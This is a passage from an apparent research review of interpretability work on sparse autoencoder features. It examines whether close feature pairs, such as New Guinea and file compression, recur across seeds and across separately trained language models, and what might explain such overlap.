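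Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared 30 per cent of their features for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per SAE) and 42 per cent for Pythia-160M (32,768 features per SAE). Across nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one SAE. Many of the unshared features still had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description does not show that a feature will reappear with another seed.

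If the two features in a pair recurred independently, a rate of 42 per cent for each would give about 18 per cent for both, and a rate of 30 per cent would give 9 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with TopK activation were less stable than those with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. The GPT-2-Small SAEs in the comparison by Gong and colleagues use TopK. A pair might be absent from GPT-2-Small's list only because that training run did not produce one of the pair's features.

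In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most features appeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The average is probably higher than in the previous study partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features as pairing each feature with its nearest counterpart.

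The unstable features were active less often and usually responded to the form of the text. Their descriptions mentioned a "substring" 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features. Some of the examples printed in *Signal in the Noise*, such as the features for "acher" and "ob", look like this type. Removing unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

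Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, as a group, occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable features did, and that this part was similar in every run, so the unstable features were not simply noise. Suppose two people each draw three arrows on the same sheet of paper, and one person's arrows point in different directions from the other's. Either person could still describe the other's arrows as combinations of their own. Similarly, each run produced different unstable features within a similar part of activation space.

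The angle between two unstable features is hard to interpret. If a run can arrive at any of many sets of directions on the same sheet, a cosine of 0.4 between two of them may result from which set it found. Comparing the sheets would be more reliable than comparing the directions, but the sheet for a group of features does not show whether the New Guinea feature is close to the file compression feature.

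Features with close neighbours seem to be more stable than others. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on one layer of Pythia-70M. They measured a feature's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A feature was stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other seeds, and unstable if it had no such match in either. In the main setting, about 64 per cent of features were stable.

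Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. If you pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one is more crowded 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought an SAE could more easily learn different directions in a crowded region.

A crowded feature could have a close match merely because many directions surround it. The researchers tested this by randomly rotating the second dictionary, which preserves the angles between its directions but destroys its correspondence with the first. No match then reached 0.7. When they instead labelled the features with the best remaining matches as stable, crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501). The count of shared pairs has no baseline of this kind.

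Matched features also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The median correlation was at most 0.03 between a feature and either its second-best match in the other SAE or its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. Close directions therefore do not usually mean that two features are active together, at least in these SAEs.

These results support the idea that the features in close pairs are real properties of the model, since crowded features recur more often than isolated ones. They don't show that the *pairs* recur. Crowding is an average over ten neighbours, many of which probably have related meanings, and a feature could be equally crowded in two runs but have different neighbours. The result also depends on how many features the SAE may use per token, and only 3.4 per cent of features were stable when that limit was 256 instead of 64. All the SAEs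 saw the same data in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match.

### Separately trained models

If one model's activation space were an exact rotation of another's, any two features close together in one would be close together in the other, because rotation preserves angles. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that the activation spaces of separately trained models are nearly rotations of each other. It compares nine versions of Pythia-70M with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

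In most layers, an SAE trained on one version of a model reconstructed the other versions' activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would. After McCann rotated a second version's activations to fit the first's, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the rotated activations.

However, good reconstruction does not require the same features. McCann ran a control on a much smaller model that had learned to match brackets. An SAE for this model explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well when their mean and covariance are roughly right, even if the data contain no meaningful features.

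Comparing when the features were active gave weaker results. The activations of the same SAE feature in two versions of Pythia-70M had an average correlation below 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers some correspondence between features, but much less than one would expect from the reconstruction figures. The correlations are also far below the median of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found for matched stable features in a single model.

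McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotation between two models is indistinguishable from a random one, but this is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without any rotation, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, a random rotation should reduce that average to about 0.18.

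The high cosines may arise because the SAEs started from the same random directions and did not move far from them. McCann used only 65,536 tokens for each model, compared with 8 billion in the study by Paulo and Belrose. Paulo and Belrose warn about this problem in another set of SAEs that all started from the same seed. If it applies here, the high cosines reflect the SAEs' starting point rather than what the models have in common. In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to especially scrutinize the claim that the rotation is random, and notes that nobody has tested the result on models with 10 billion or more parameters.

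Lan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, mostly within the same family, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. After matching features by activity, they discarded pairings based on punctuation or spaces, those that shared none of their five most activating tokens, and those in which several features had the same counterpart. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairings. They then compared how the two models arranged these features, using two measures:

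| Gemma-2-2B layer 11 and Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | Matched features | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

*Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) finds combinations of coordinates in the two models that correlate across the matched features. Because these combinations can stretch some directions and shrink others, a high score does not mean that the angles between features match in the two models. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares pairs more directly. It calculates the distance between every two features in each model, then correlates the rankings of these distances between the models. For unit-length directions, a shorter distance means a higher cosine.

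The RSA score of 0.195 is far above chance, so the models share some of their overall pattern. But it means that one model's ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other's, even for a favourable fifth of the features in two models from the same family. Lan and colleagues also found sets of features with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03, so models can have similar features arranged differently.

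The arrangement of features was more similar within some topics. Between middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were paired at random. These scores are for features within one topic, so they don't show whether a pair that crosses topics, like New Guinea and file compression, has a similar arrangement in both models.

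Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version whose weights were random except for the word vectors, and found little similarity. This suggests that the shared arrangement comes from training. Running the whole matching procedure on two models with random weights would be a more direct control for the shared pairs, because any pairs found that way would have to come from the text, the SAEs or the glosses.

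In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that models from different families can share features. They trained one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. These models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first cut each text into the shortest pieces whose boundaries all four models shared. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determined which features were active, and in the other half, one model picked at random determined this for all four.

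When features were selected independently for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for SAEs trained on each model separately. Its feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs whose features were matched after training. A code computed from one model's activations could explain about 75 per cent of the variance in another's.

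Some of this agreement is a product of the method. If all the models must use the same features on a token, those features will be active together whether or not they mean the same thing. Ognev and colleagues therefore also measured the correlations with each model's active features selected separately. This is a fairer test, although training had still optimized each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations.

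With a shared dictionary, one could test whether close pairs recur across models without using glosses to match features. Each model has its own decoder direction for every feature, so one could calculate the cosines between all directions within each model and list the pairs above 0.4. The recurrence rate would be the share of pairs on one model's list that also appear on another's, and shuffling the feature numbers in one model would give a chance baseline. One would need glosses, or preferably the activating texts, only afterwards, to decide which recurring pairs consist of unrelated features.

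This test could mislead if the shared SAE blends two properties into one feature, because it may do so in all the models at once, and the overlap would look like a pattern shared by the models. A pair would be more convincing if it also appeared in SAEs trained separately on each model, with several seeds and with features matched by activity. For Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, researchers could cut the texts into common pieces, as Ognev and colleagues did, and check whether features active on the same pieces have the same close neighbours.

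## Whether shared pairs have the same effect in larger models

Features can be compared across models by their effects rather than by their glosses, activity or directions. Suppose a feature for programming data types overlaps with a feature for locations in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. If the same overlap exists in a third model, text about data types should make place names slightly more likely in that model too. Testing this prediction doesn't require a gloss, an SAE or a rotation for the third model.

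A shared effect would be stronger evidence than a shared description, because a description mostly covers what triggers a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that a feature's activations on input text poorly predict whether steering along it will work. However, models trained on English learn many of the same word associations, so a word could make place names more likely in every model even if no two feature directions were close together. To support shared geometry, the effect should increase with interference, exceed the effect of comparable text, and appear for the same kinds of word as in the two small models.

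### Placing words before a sentence

Gong and colleagues tested eight kinds of target word on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. For each kind, a language model wrote 400 to 800 unfinished sentences that such a word could complete. The researchers then used the small models' SAEs to sort the vocabulary into three sets. High-interference words strongly activate a feature that has a cosine of at least 0.5 with a target feature but a gloss similarity below 0.3. Low-interference words meet the same criteria, except that the cosine is between 0.2 and 0.5. The remaining words form the "random" set.

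The researchers placed words from one set before a sentence and counted how often a target word entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened for locations in 20.78 per cent of trials with high-interference words and 18.24 per cent of trials with random words.

High-interference words did significantly better than random ones in 15 of the 24 combinations of word type and larger model, by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Five of the 15 were in Llama-3.1-8B, four in Gemma-2-9B and six in Llama-3.1-70B. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the 5 per cent level, and 11 of the 15 had p-values below 0.001. The high-interference words therefore almost certainly differ from the random ones in some way that affects larger models.

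The p-values may still be too small. For persons in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were 19.20 and 16.86 per cent. In an ordinary comparison of two percentages, that difference reaches p < 0.001 only with about 5,800 trials per set. The researchers had at most about 800 sentences, so they would have had to use each one several times to run that many trials. Trials that share a sentence tend to have similar outcomes, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence.

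The effect was also uneven. Locations, numbers and scientific terms, which the main text of the paper presents, account for eight of the 15 significant results. An appendix lists the other five types as lacking strong generalizability. For those five, the differences between high-interference and random words, in percentage points, were as follows (an asterisk marks a significant gain):

| Target words | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
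|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | −3.3 | +2.3* | +2.3* | +0.3 | +2.3* |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9* | +2.6* | +1.4* |
| Emotions | +5.5* | +3.1* | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5* |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Times | +4.0* | +10.1* | −0.4 | +1.5* | −0.8 |

The average gain across the 15 results for larger models in this table is 0.9 points. Colours show no significant gain in any model. Some of the losses may be as reliable as the gains, since the researchers marked a 2.3-point gain for persons in GPT-2-Small as highly significant but left a 3.4-point loss for animals unmarked.

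More interference did not always mean a larger effect. In three of the 15 significant cases, low-interference words had a larger effect than high-interference ones. For persons in Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets were nearly equal, at 19.08 and 19.20 per cent. The results for animals fit the prediction better, because in all three larger models low-interference words had about the same effect as random ones, and only high-interference words had a clearly larger effect.

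### Effects missing from the small models

But neither small model shows the animal result, since high-interference words did worse than random ones for animals in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Both small models show a clear effect for emotions and times, but it reappears in only two of six cases in the larger models. Within these five types, an effect in the small models is therefore a poor predictor of one in the larger models.

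Of the eight types, Pythia-70M shows a significant gain for three (locations, emotions and times) and GPT-2-Small for five. For scientific terms, random words did better in Pythia-70M, but at least two of the three larger models show the expected gain. It is hard to say that an effect has transferred from a small model that does not show it, although the comparison is not exact because the researchers tested each small model with its own word sets and the larger models with a combination of the two.

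Instruction tuning, which Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small did not have, may have caused some of the effects that appear only in the larger models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examined links between numbers and animals in Llama-3.2-1B, such as "747" and "eagles". Telling the model that it loves a linked number makes it more likely to name the animal as its favourite. For eagles, owls, wolves, bears and some others, the link was present in the instruction-tuned model but not in its base model. Repeating the word test on the base versions of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 would show whether the animal effect depends on instruction tuning.

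Gong and colleagues write in their abstract that the interventions "transfer reliably" to larger models and produce predictable shifts in behaviour. "Reliably" fairly describes the results for locations, numbers and scientific terms, where eight of nine are significant, although the shifts are small. It does not describe the results for the other five types, since only seven of 15 are significant. Calling the shifts predictable would also require a way to tell in advance which types will work.

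### The words used for comparison

The result depends on what the random words are like. For locations in Pythia-70M, 10,185 words qualified as high-interference, but 9,535 of them also qualified as low-interference. The researchers removed the overlap from both sets, which left 650 high-interference words, about 25,400 low-interference words and 13,323 random ones. A word that strongly activates many features is more likely to qualify for both sets, so the remaining 650 are probably unusual words. The random words are also unusual, because they do not strongly activate any of the interfering features. The procedure does not match the sets on word frequency, length or part of speech.

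Such differences can affect a model's predictions. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) studied whether reading one sentence makes a model favour the same grammatical structure in the next, and found a larger effect when the first sentence was less frequent or less plausible. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) found that the size of the effect depended on the comparison text. After an unrelated sentence with the structure of "gave the book to Mary", all three models used that structure more often than with no preceding text. When the comparison was a preceding sentence with a different structure, the differences were smaller and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

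Gong and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. In their broader prompt experiment on the small models, they used text from features with a cosine below 0.1 instead of random words, because random words might activate a feature for random text or spelling errors, whose interference with the target is unknown. The same objection applies to the random words in the test on larger models.

Another possible influence is *contextual entrainment*, in which a token becomes more likely to come next because it has already appeared in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this as the rise in a token's log-probability when the text containing it comes before the question. One of the printed examples for Llama-3.1-8B may include this effect. When the researchers placed "(placement from placement)" before "In the next weekend we will go to",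 the probability of "Paris" rose by 1.1 percentage points and that of a double asterisk by 1.0. In the broader prompt experiment, they had enclosed the added text in double asterisks. If they did so here too, those asterisks probably explain the double asterisk's rise.

Entrainment also makes it hard to judge the size of the interference effect. One condition used the target's own words, which might be expected to have the largest effect. For persons in Llama-3.1-8B, these words succeeded 38.85 per cent of the time, 22 points more than random words. The high-interference words produced about a tenth of that gain, but much of the 22 points could come from repeating names already in the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the target's own words did worse than random ones for animals, at 26.09 compared with 38.47 per cent, which makes a gain of 2.6 points from unrelated words hard to interpret.

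A good control would keep the same high-interference words and change the target, placing the words selected for animals before sentences about locations and the words selected for locations before sentences about animals. If the words selected for locations raise the probability of place names more than the words selected for animals do, the effect is specific to the target. If both sets raise it equally, the cause is something they share, such as rarity. Matching the sets for frequency and length would make the comparison more precise. The control would also have to exclude words that often occur near the target words in ordinary text, because a model could learn those associations without any overlap between features.

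### Words that both small models select

For the larger models, the researchers took the union of the word sets from Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, so a word could enter the high-interference set because of just one of them. The same word could also be in the random set because of the other, unless a later step removed such cases. The test therefore covers overlaps found in either small model, not just those the two share.

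An early version of the study used only words that passed the threshold in both models. For locations, 1,309 words passed the 0.5 threshold in Pythia-70M, 932 passed it in GPT-2-Small, and 193 passed it in both. Each model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so two unrelated lists of these lengths would share at most about 24 words on average. The overlap is real, though perhaps not very interesting, because many of the high-interference tokens were line breaks and similar marks that could activate a wide range of features in any model.

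The early results were also stronger. For one target type, high-interference words brought a target into the top ten predictions nearly twice as often as random words did (11.2 vs 5.7 per cent in one larger model and 12.3 vs 7.0 per cent in the other). The later version counts the top 30 predictions instead of the top ten, among other changes, so we can't attribute the stronger early results to the choice of words. Testing the shared words separately from those that only one small model selected would show whether sharing matters.

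### Steering Llama-3.1-8B with gradients

The strongest result comes from steering with token gradients. Gong and colleagues computed the same kind of gradient in Llama-3.1-8B for text that activates an interfering feature in the small models. Adding it to the activations brought relevant words into the top ten predictions more than 95 per cent of the time. They tested about 100 sentences for each of three target types and steered only the first half of the model's layers. Unlike the prompt test, this method requires access to the model's internals.

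Some shifts were large. A gradient from a feature for "phrases indicating topics of discussion or content focus" raised the probability of "love" after "His body language suggests he secretly" by 45.7 percentage points. But similar gradients had quite different effects in different sentences. Gradients from a feature for statistics and performance metrics raised the probability of "Afghanistan" after a sentence about a rebel base, and of "Paul" after "Nobody expected the mysterious package to be from". The sentence seems to determine which words become more likely at least as much as the feature does.

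The researchers chose the steering strength that maximized the effect, and they report no random directions tuned in the same way on Llama-3.1-8B. Without that comparison, the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence about interference. In the small models they tried 16 strengths for each gradient. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Attempts at different strengths are not independent, so the chance per attempt would have to be higher to reach 95 per cent, but searching over layers and source texts as well would lower the chance required. The gradient effects in the small models also hardly depended on interference, which is a reason to expect the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

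Random directions sometimes have considerable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the studied outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and 7.8 at a higher one, although the targeted direction had a much larger effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a score for Gemma-2-9B's output unchanged at about 3.22, while a direction for analogies raised it to 3.94. Because the effect of random directions varies this much, researchers have to measure it in each experiment. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives each random vector the same length as the targeted push. For the gradient test, each random vector would also need the same search over strengths and layers, and gradients from features with low interference would be a closer comparison than random vectors.

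Strong steering probably damaged the model as well. The researchers reduced 174 location vectors to a quarter of their strength and tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Even at this strength, 149 vectors lowered the model's accuracy and 25 raised it. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.77 per cent from a baseline of 77.2 per cent. A few vectors lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent and still had a visible effect. With one of these, taken from a feature for numerical data that may need sorting, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 13 per cent after "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in".

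### Three pairs traced across models

Gong and colleagues also list three particular pairs that they believe occur in several models. The numbers here are the layers where they place each pair:

| Pair | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations; programming data types | 4 | 6 | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| Numerical values; emotional states | 1 | – | 23 | 34 | – |
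| Medical and cell biology; punctuation and formatting | 0 | 2 | 30 | 11 | – |

These pairs were found by starting from the prompt tests in which high-interference words had the clearest advantage, then looking for the features responsible. The list therefore contains some of the best cases and can't be used to estimate how common such pairs are. Only the first pair appears in all five models, and the second is missing from GPT-2-Small. The third includes a vague description about formatting, so its matches are less certain.

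The researchers had SAE directions only for the small models, so they estimated the pairs' positions in the larger models by comparing activation patterns with those for short neutral prompts such as "In the weekend". The estimates do not follow a clear pattern. The biology pair is in the first layer of Pythia-70M but almost at the end of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The pair could occur at different depths in the two models, or the difference could come from the uncertain method.

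Nobody measured the cosine between the two features of a pair in a larger model. SAEs exist for Gemma-2-9B, so one could match the features for locations and programming data types by activity, then calculate the cosine between their decoder directions. If the cosine were above 0.4, one could then check whether pairs with higher cosines in Gemma-2-9B also have stronger effects on its predictions.

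## Why separately trained models might place the same features together

Even if better tests confirmed that features for New Guinea and file compression lie close together in many models, we would still not know why. The overlap might be an accident of training, a consequence of the training text, or an artifact of the SAEs. These explanations lead to different predictions about when the pair should recur.

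### Overlap by accident

A neural network starts training with random weights, so each neuron is by chance slightly more sensitive to some features than to others, and training strengthens the useful sensitivities. If one neuron happens to be the most sensitive to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this *incidental polysemanticity* and show that it can arise even when a network has ample neurons for all its features.

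Pairs that arise this way should hardly ever recur in a second network. Suppose a network has 256 features and 4,096 neurons. Any two features have a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting with the same most sensitive neuron. There are 32,640 possible pairs, so about eight will share a neuron in this way. A second network with different random weights will also have about eight such pairs, but the expected number that occur in both networks is 32,640/4,096², or about 0.002.

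Gong and colleagues write that their results directly challenge theories of this kind. But Lecomte and colleagues say incidental polysemanticity can operate alongside a shortage of room, as a second cause. A model could therefore have some pairs that recur and many that are accidental. Estimating how much of the overlap is accidental requires knowing what share of the close pairs recur, which is one of the two numbers missing from *Signal in the Noise*.

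The accident account is also about neurons, while the shared pairs are defined by the angle between two feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a neuron can be polysemantic even if all the feature directions are perpendicular, because the directions may not line up with the neurons. In the simplest networks that show incidental polysemanticity, two features still share a neuron after training only if they use it with opposite signs, which gives a cosine near −1. The shared pairs have cosines above +0.4, so this kind of accident would not produce them even in one model.

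### Recurrence as a test of what is real

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied accidental overlap between directions. Their network compresses a list of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The matrix WᵀW contains one weight for each pair of features. The weights on its diagonal connect each feature to itself, and the reconstruction needs them. Every other weight is the overlap between two feature directions (their cosine multiplied by their lengths). The researchers call these *interference weights*, because they worsen the reconstruction or at least do not improve it.

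Two networks were trained with different seeds on 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 per cent of the time. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were independent between the networks, so two features that overlapped in the first were no more likely than any other pair to overlap in the second. After longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more orderly but still did not agree.

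If language models behave like this, a connection probably helps the model if it appears with every seed and is probably noise if it appears only once. A pair like New Guinea and file compression would then be worth explaining if it recurred more often than expected by chance.

The test can fail because interference can recur too. When Olah and colleagues looked for a more realistic toy model, they had trouble finding one in which two training runs gave usefully different results. In some settings, both runs reached the same ideal arrangement, including its interference. In others, each run ended in one of two arrangements with very different weights. The researchers found a setting that avoided both problems, but only if they stopped training early. They describe the work as very preliminary.

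The features in the main experiment were also independent of one another, unlike features of text. An appendix describes an experiment with two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some overlaps between the sets were strongly negative. So the data can influence where features overlap even if the overlap itself is useless.

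### Overlap that helps reconstruction

The example of "December" and "Christmas" from Prieto and colleagues shows how overlap can be useful. Their network has the same form as the one above, and its reconstruction of a single feature is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_i\,|\mathbf{w}_i|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j) + b_i\Big)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if word i appears in a passage and 0 otherwise, **w**<sub>i</sub> is the word's direction, and b<sub>i</sub> is a constant. The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum comes from the other words in the passage, each multiplied by its overlap with word i.

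Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.3 with both "December" and "snow", and the constant is −0.3. The correct reading is 1 if "Christmas" is in the passage and 0 otherwise:

| Words in the passage | Reading for "Christmas" |
|---|---|
| Christmas, December, snow | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 |
| Christmas | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| December | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
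| December, snow | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 |

The reading is right when "Christmas" appears in its usual context and poor otherwise. If passages with that context are common enough, the overlap reduces the average error.

Prieto and colleagues trained such networks on 10,000 common words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from a passage containing only that word. In real passages, where related words surrounded it, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles".

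Whether a network uses overlap in this way depends on its size and training. If it filters out overlap as noise, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features, here 10,000. If it relies on correlations instead, the ideal total is only the number of dimensions, 200 in the smallest network shown. Many training procedures use *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favours the second solution. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but the clusters reappeared with weight decay.

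Under this account, any two models trained on similar text and under enough pressure to compress it should place "December" near "Christmas". The recurrence would be real, but it would reflect only which words appear together. If the account is right, the features in shared pairs should also appear in the same passages more often than they would by chance, which anyone with the SAEs could check.

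The training text could explain the overlap between New Guinea and file compression even if the two rarely appear together, because they may still appear in similar contexts. "Sofa" and "couch" seldom appear in the same sentence, but both appear with "cushion" and "living room", and a network with limited capacity may give them similar directions. Lists of country codes and lists of file extensions both contain many short abbreviations, so New Guinea and file compression might overlap for a similar reason, though nobody has checked this.

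A recurring arrangement might have causes other than correlated words. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to work out the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no correlations between cities to learn, but it still learned a map. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Neighbouring cities had similar values along the map directions because the task required coordinates. Features in a language model could likewise recur together because they have similar values of some quantity that the model needs for prediction.

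The word experiment does not account for word order, and a language model does much more than reconstruct its input. Prieto and colleagues also do not have a complete theory of when a network uses overlap and when it filters overlap out.

### When the data fix the whole arrangement

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied the correlations in the data and measured how similar the resulting networks were. Each input contained different amounts of evidence for several classes. The network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then pick the class with the most evidence. In one set-up, seven classes shared two dimensions.

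The researchers then looked for *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an input that make the network choose the wrong class even though the correct class stays the same. The best perturbation depends on the overlaps between the class directions. If two networks have the same angles between these directions, the same perturbation is best for both, even if one network's directions are a rotation of the other's. So the more closely two networks' overlaps agree, the better a perturbation found on one should work on the other.

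They compared 45 pairs of networks, differing only in their seeds, for each of three kinds of data:

| Correlations in the data | Arrangement across seeds | Perturbations that also worked on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varied freely | 5% |
| Classes active in fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Classes correlated in a ring, each most strongly with its neighbours | Nearly identical | 98% |

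This is the clearest evidence that data alone can make overlaps recur. It also provides a mechanism for what Gong and colleagues reported in larger models, since adding the same words could have the same side effect in any model with the same overlaps. Their gains of 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points may suggest that language models share much less of their geometry than the networks trained on ring-shaped data, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

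The ring also shows how two unrelated features could end up with the same angle between them in every model. Classes on opposite sides of the ring are rarely active together and have no direct connection. Their positions are fixed because each has to fit beside its neighbours, which have to fit beside theirs. If the same happens in language models, New Guinea's closeness to file compression may have little to do with either topic and depend on the positions of hundreds of other features.

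Gong and colleagues favour the view that polysemantic structures are stable, higher-order patterns rather than unintended by-products. An overlap like the one between distant classes on the ring is both, because it recurs reliably but is a by-product of other relations. Studying the two features alone would therefore never explain it.

How far this applies to language models is unclear. Seven directions in a plane have very little freedom, whereas a feature in 512 dimensions can move in many ways without disturbing its closest relatives. Stevinson and colleagues did find stable arrangements in realistic image classifiers. They trained each classifier with five seeds and inserted a narrow layer before the final one. The angles between the final layer's class directions can be read straight from the weights, so the comparison needed no SAEs or glosses. The researchers correlated these cosines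 between seeds:

| Image collection | Dimensions per class | Average size of overlap | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Even overlaps averaging 0.06 recurred across the image classifiers. This is far more agreement than Lan and colleagues found between SAE features in two Gemma models, where the rankings of distances had a correlation of 0.195. The studies used different measures, and the image classifiers, unlike the Gemma models, were identical apart from their seeds. But part of the gap may come from the SAEs and from imperfect matching of features, in which case language models share more of their geometry than the Gemma result suggests.

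The correlations cover all pairs of classes, and the recurring overlaps the researchers describe are mostly easy to understand, such as "cat" lying closer to "dog" than to most other classes. The results do not show how many unrelated classes lie close together in every run.

### Perpendicular or clustered

The two studies seem to disagree about features that are often active together, though four researchers worked on both. In the experiment with fixed pairs, Stevinson and colleagues found that partners ended up perpendicular. They use the term *interference avoidance* for giving features that often occur together directions that interfere with each other as little as possible. Prieto and colleagues found that words cluster when they often occur together. Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks filter out interference or use it.

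Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Suppose a network must choose between classes A and B when both are present, with evidence of 0.8 and 0.7. If their directions are perpendicular, the readings differ by 0.1. With an overlap of 0.4, the readings are 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.08 and 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.02, so the difference shrinks to 0.06 and the network is more likely to pick the wrong class. When the task is to recall which words were in a passage, the network doesn't have to choose between them, and the presence of one word is useful evidence that the other was there too.

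Features correlated only in separate pairs still vary in many independent ways, so a network can't compress them much. Text, by contrast, has broad themes, and a few directions can capture much of its variation. The arrangement of features also depends on the number of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 12 features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle, with correlated features side by side. With six to ten, it put features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular.

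A language model has to compare possible next tokens and also use context as a hint, so both patterns may occur in one model. If clustering produced the shared pairs, the two features should occur in the same passages unusually often. If interference avoidance did, they should occur together unusually rarely, because overlap does the least harm between features that rarely co-occur. Lim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the activations of a feature and its nearest neighbour on the same tokens, but features can share a passage without activating on the same token, just as the words "December" and "Christmas" can. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to count how often the paired features occur in the same passages.

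### Overlap with and without meaning

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. *Incidental interference* occurs between features that almost never appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. A model can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. *Structural interference* occurs when the features' arrangement represents a relation between them. For example, the days of the week form a circle that reflects their order.

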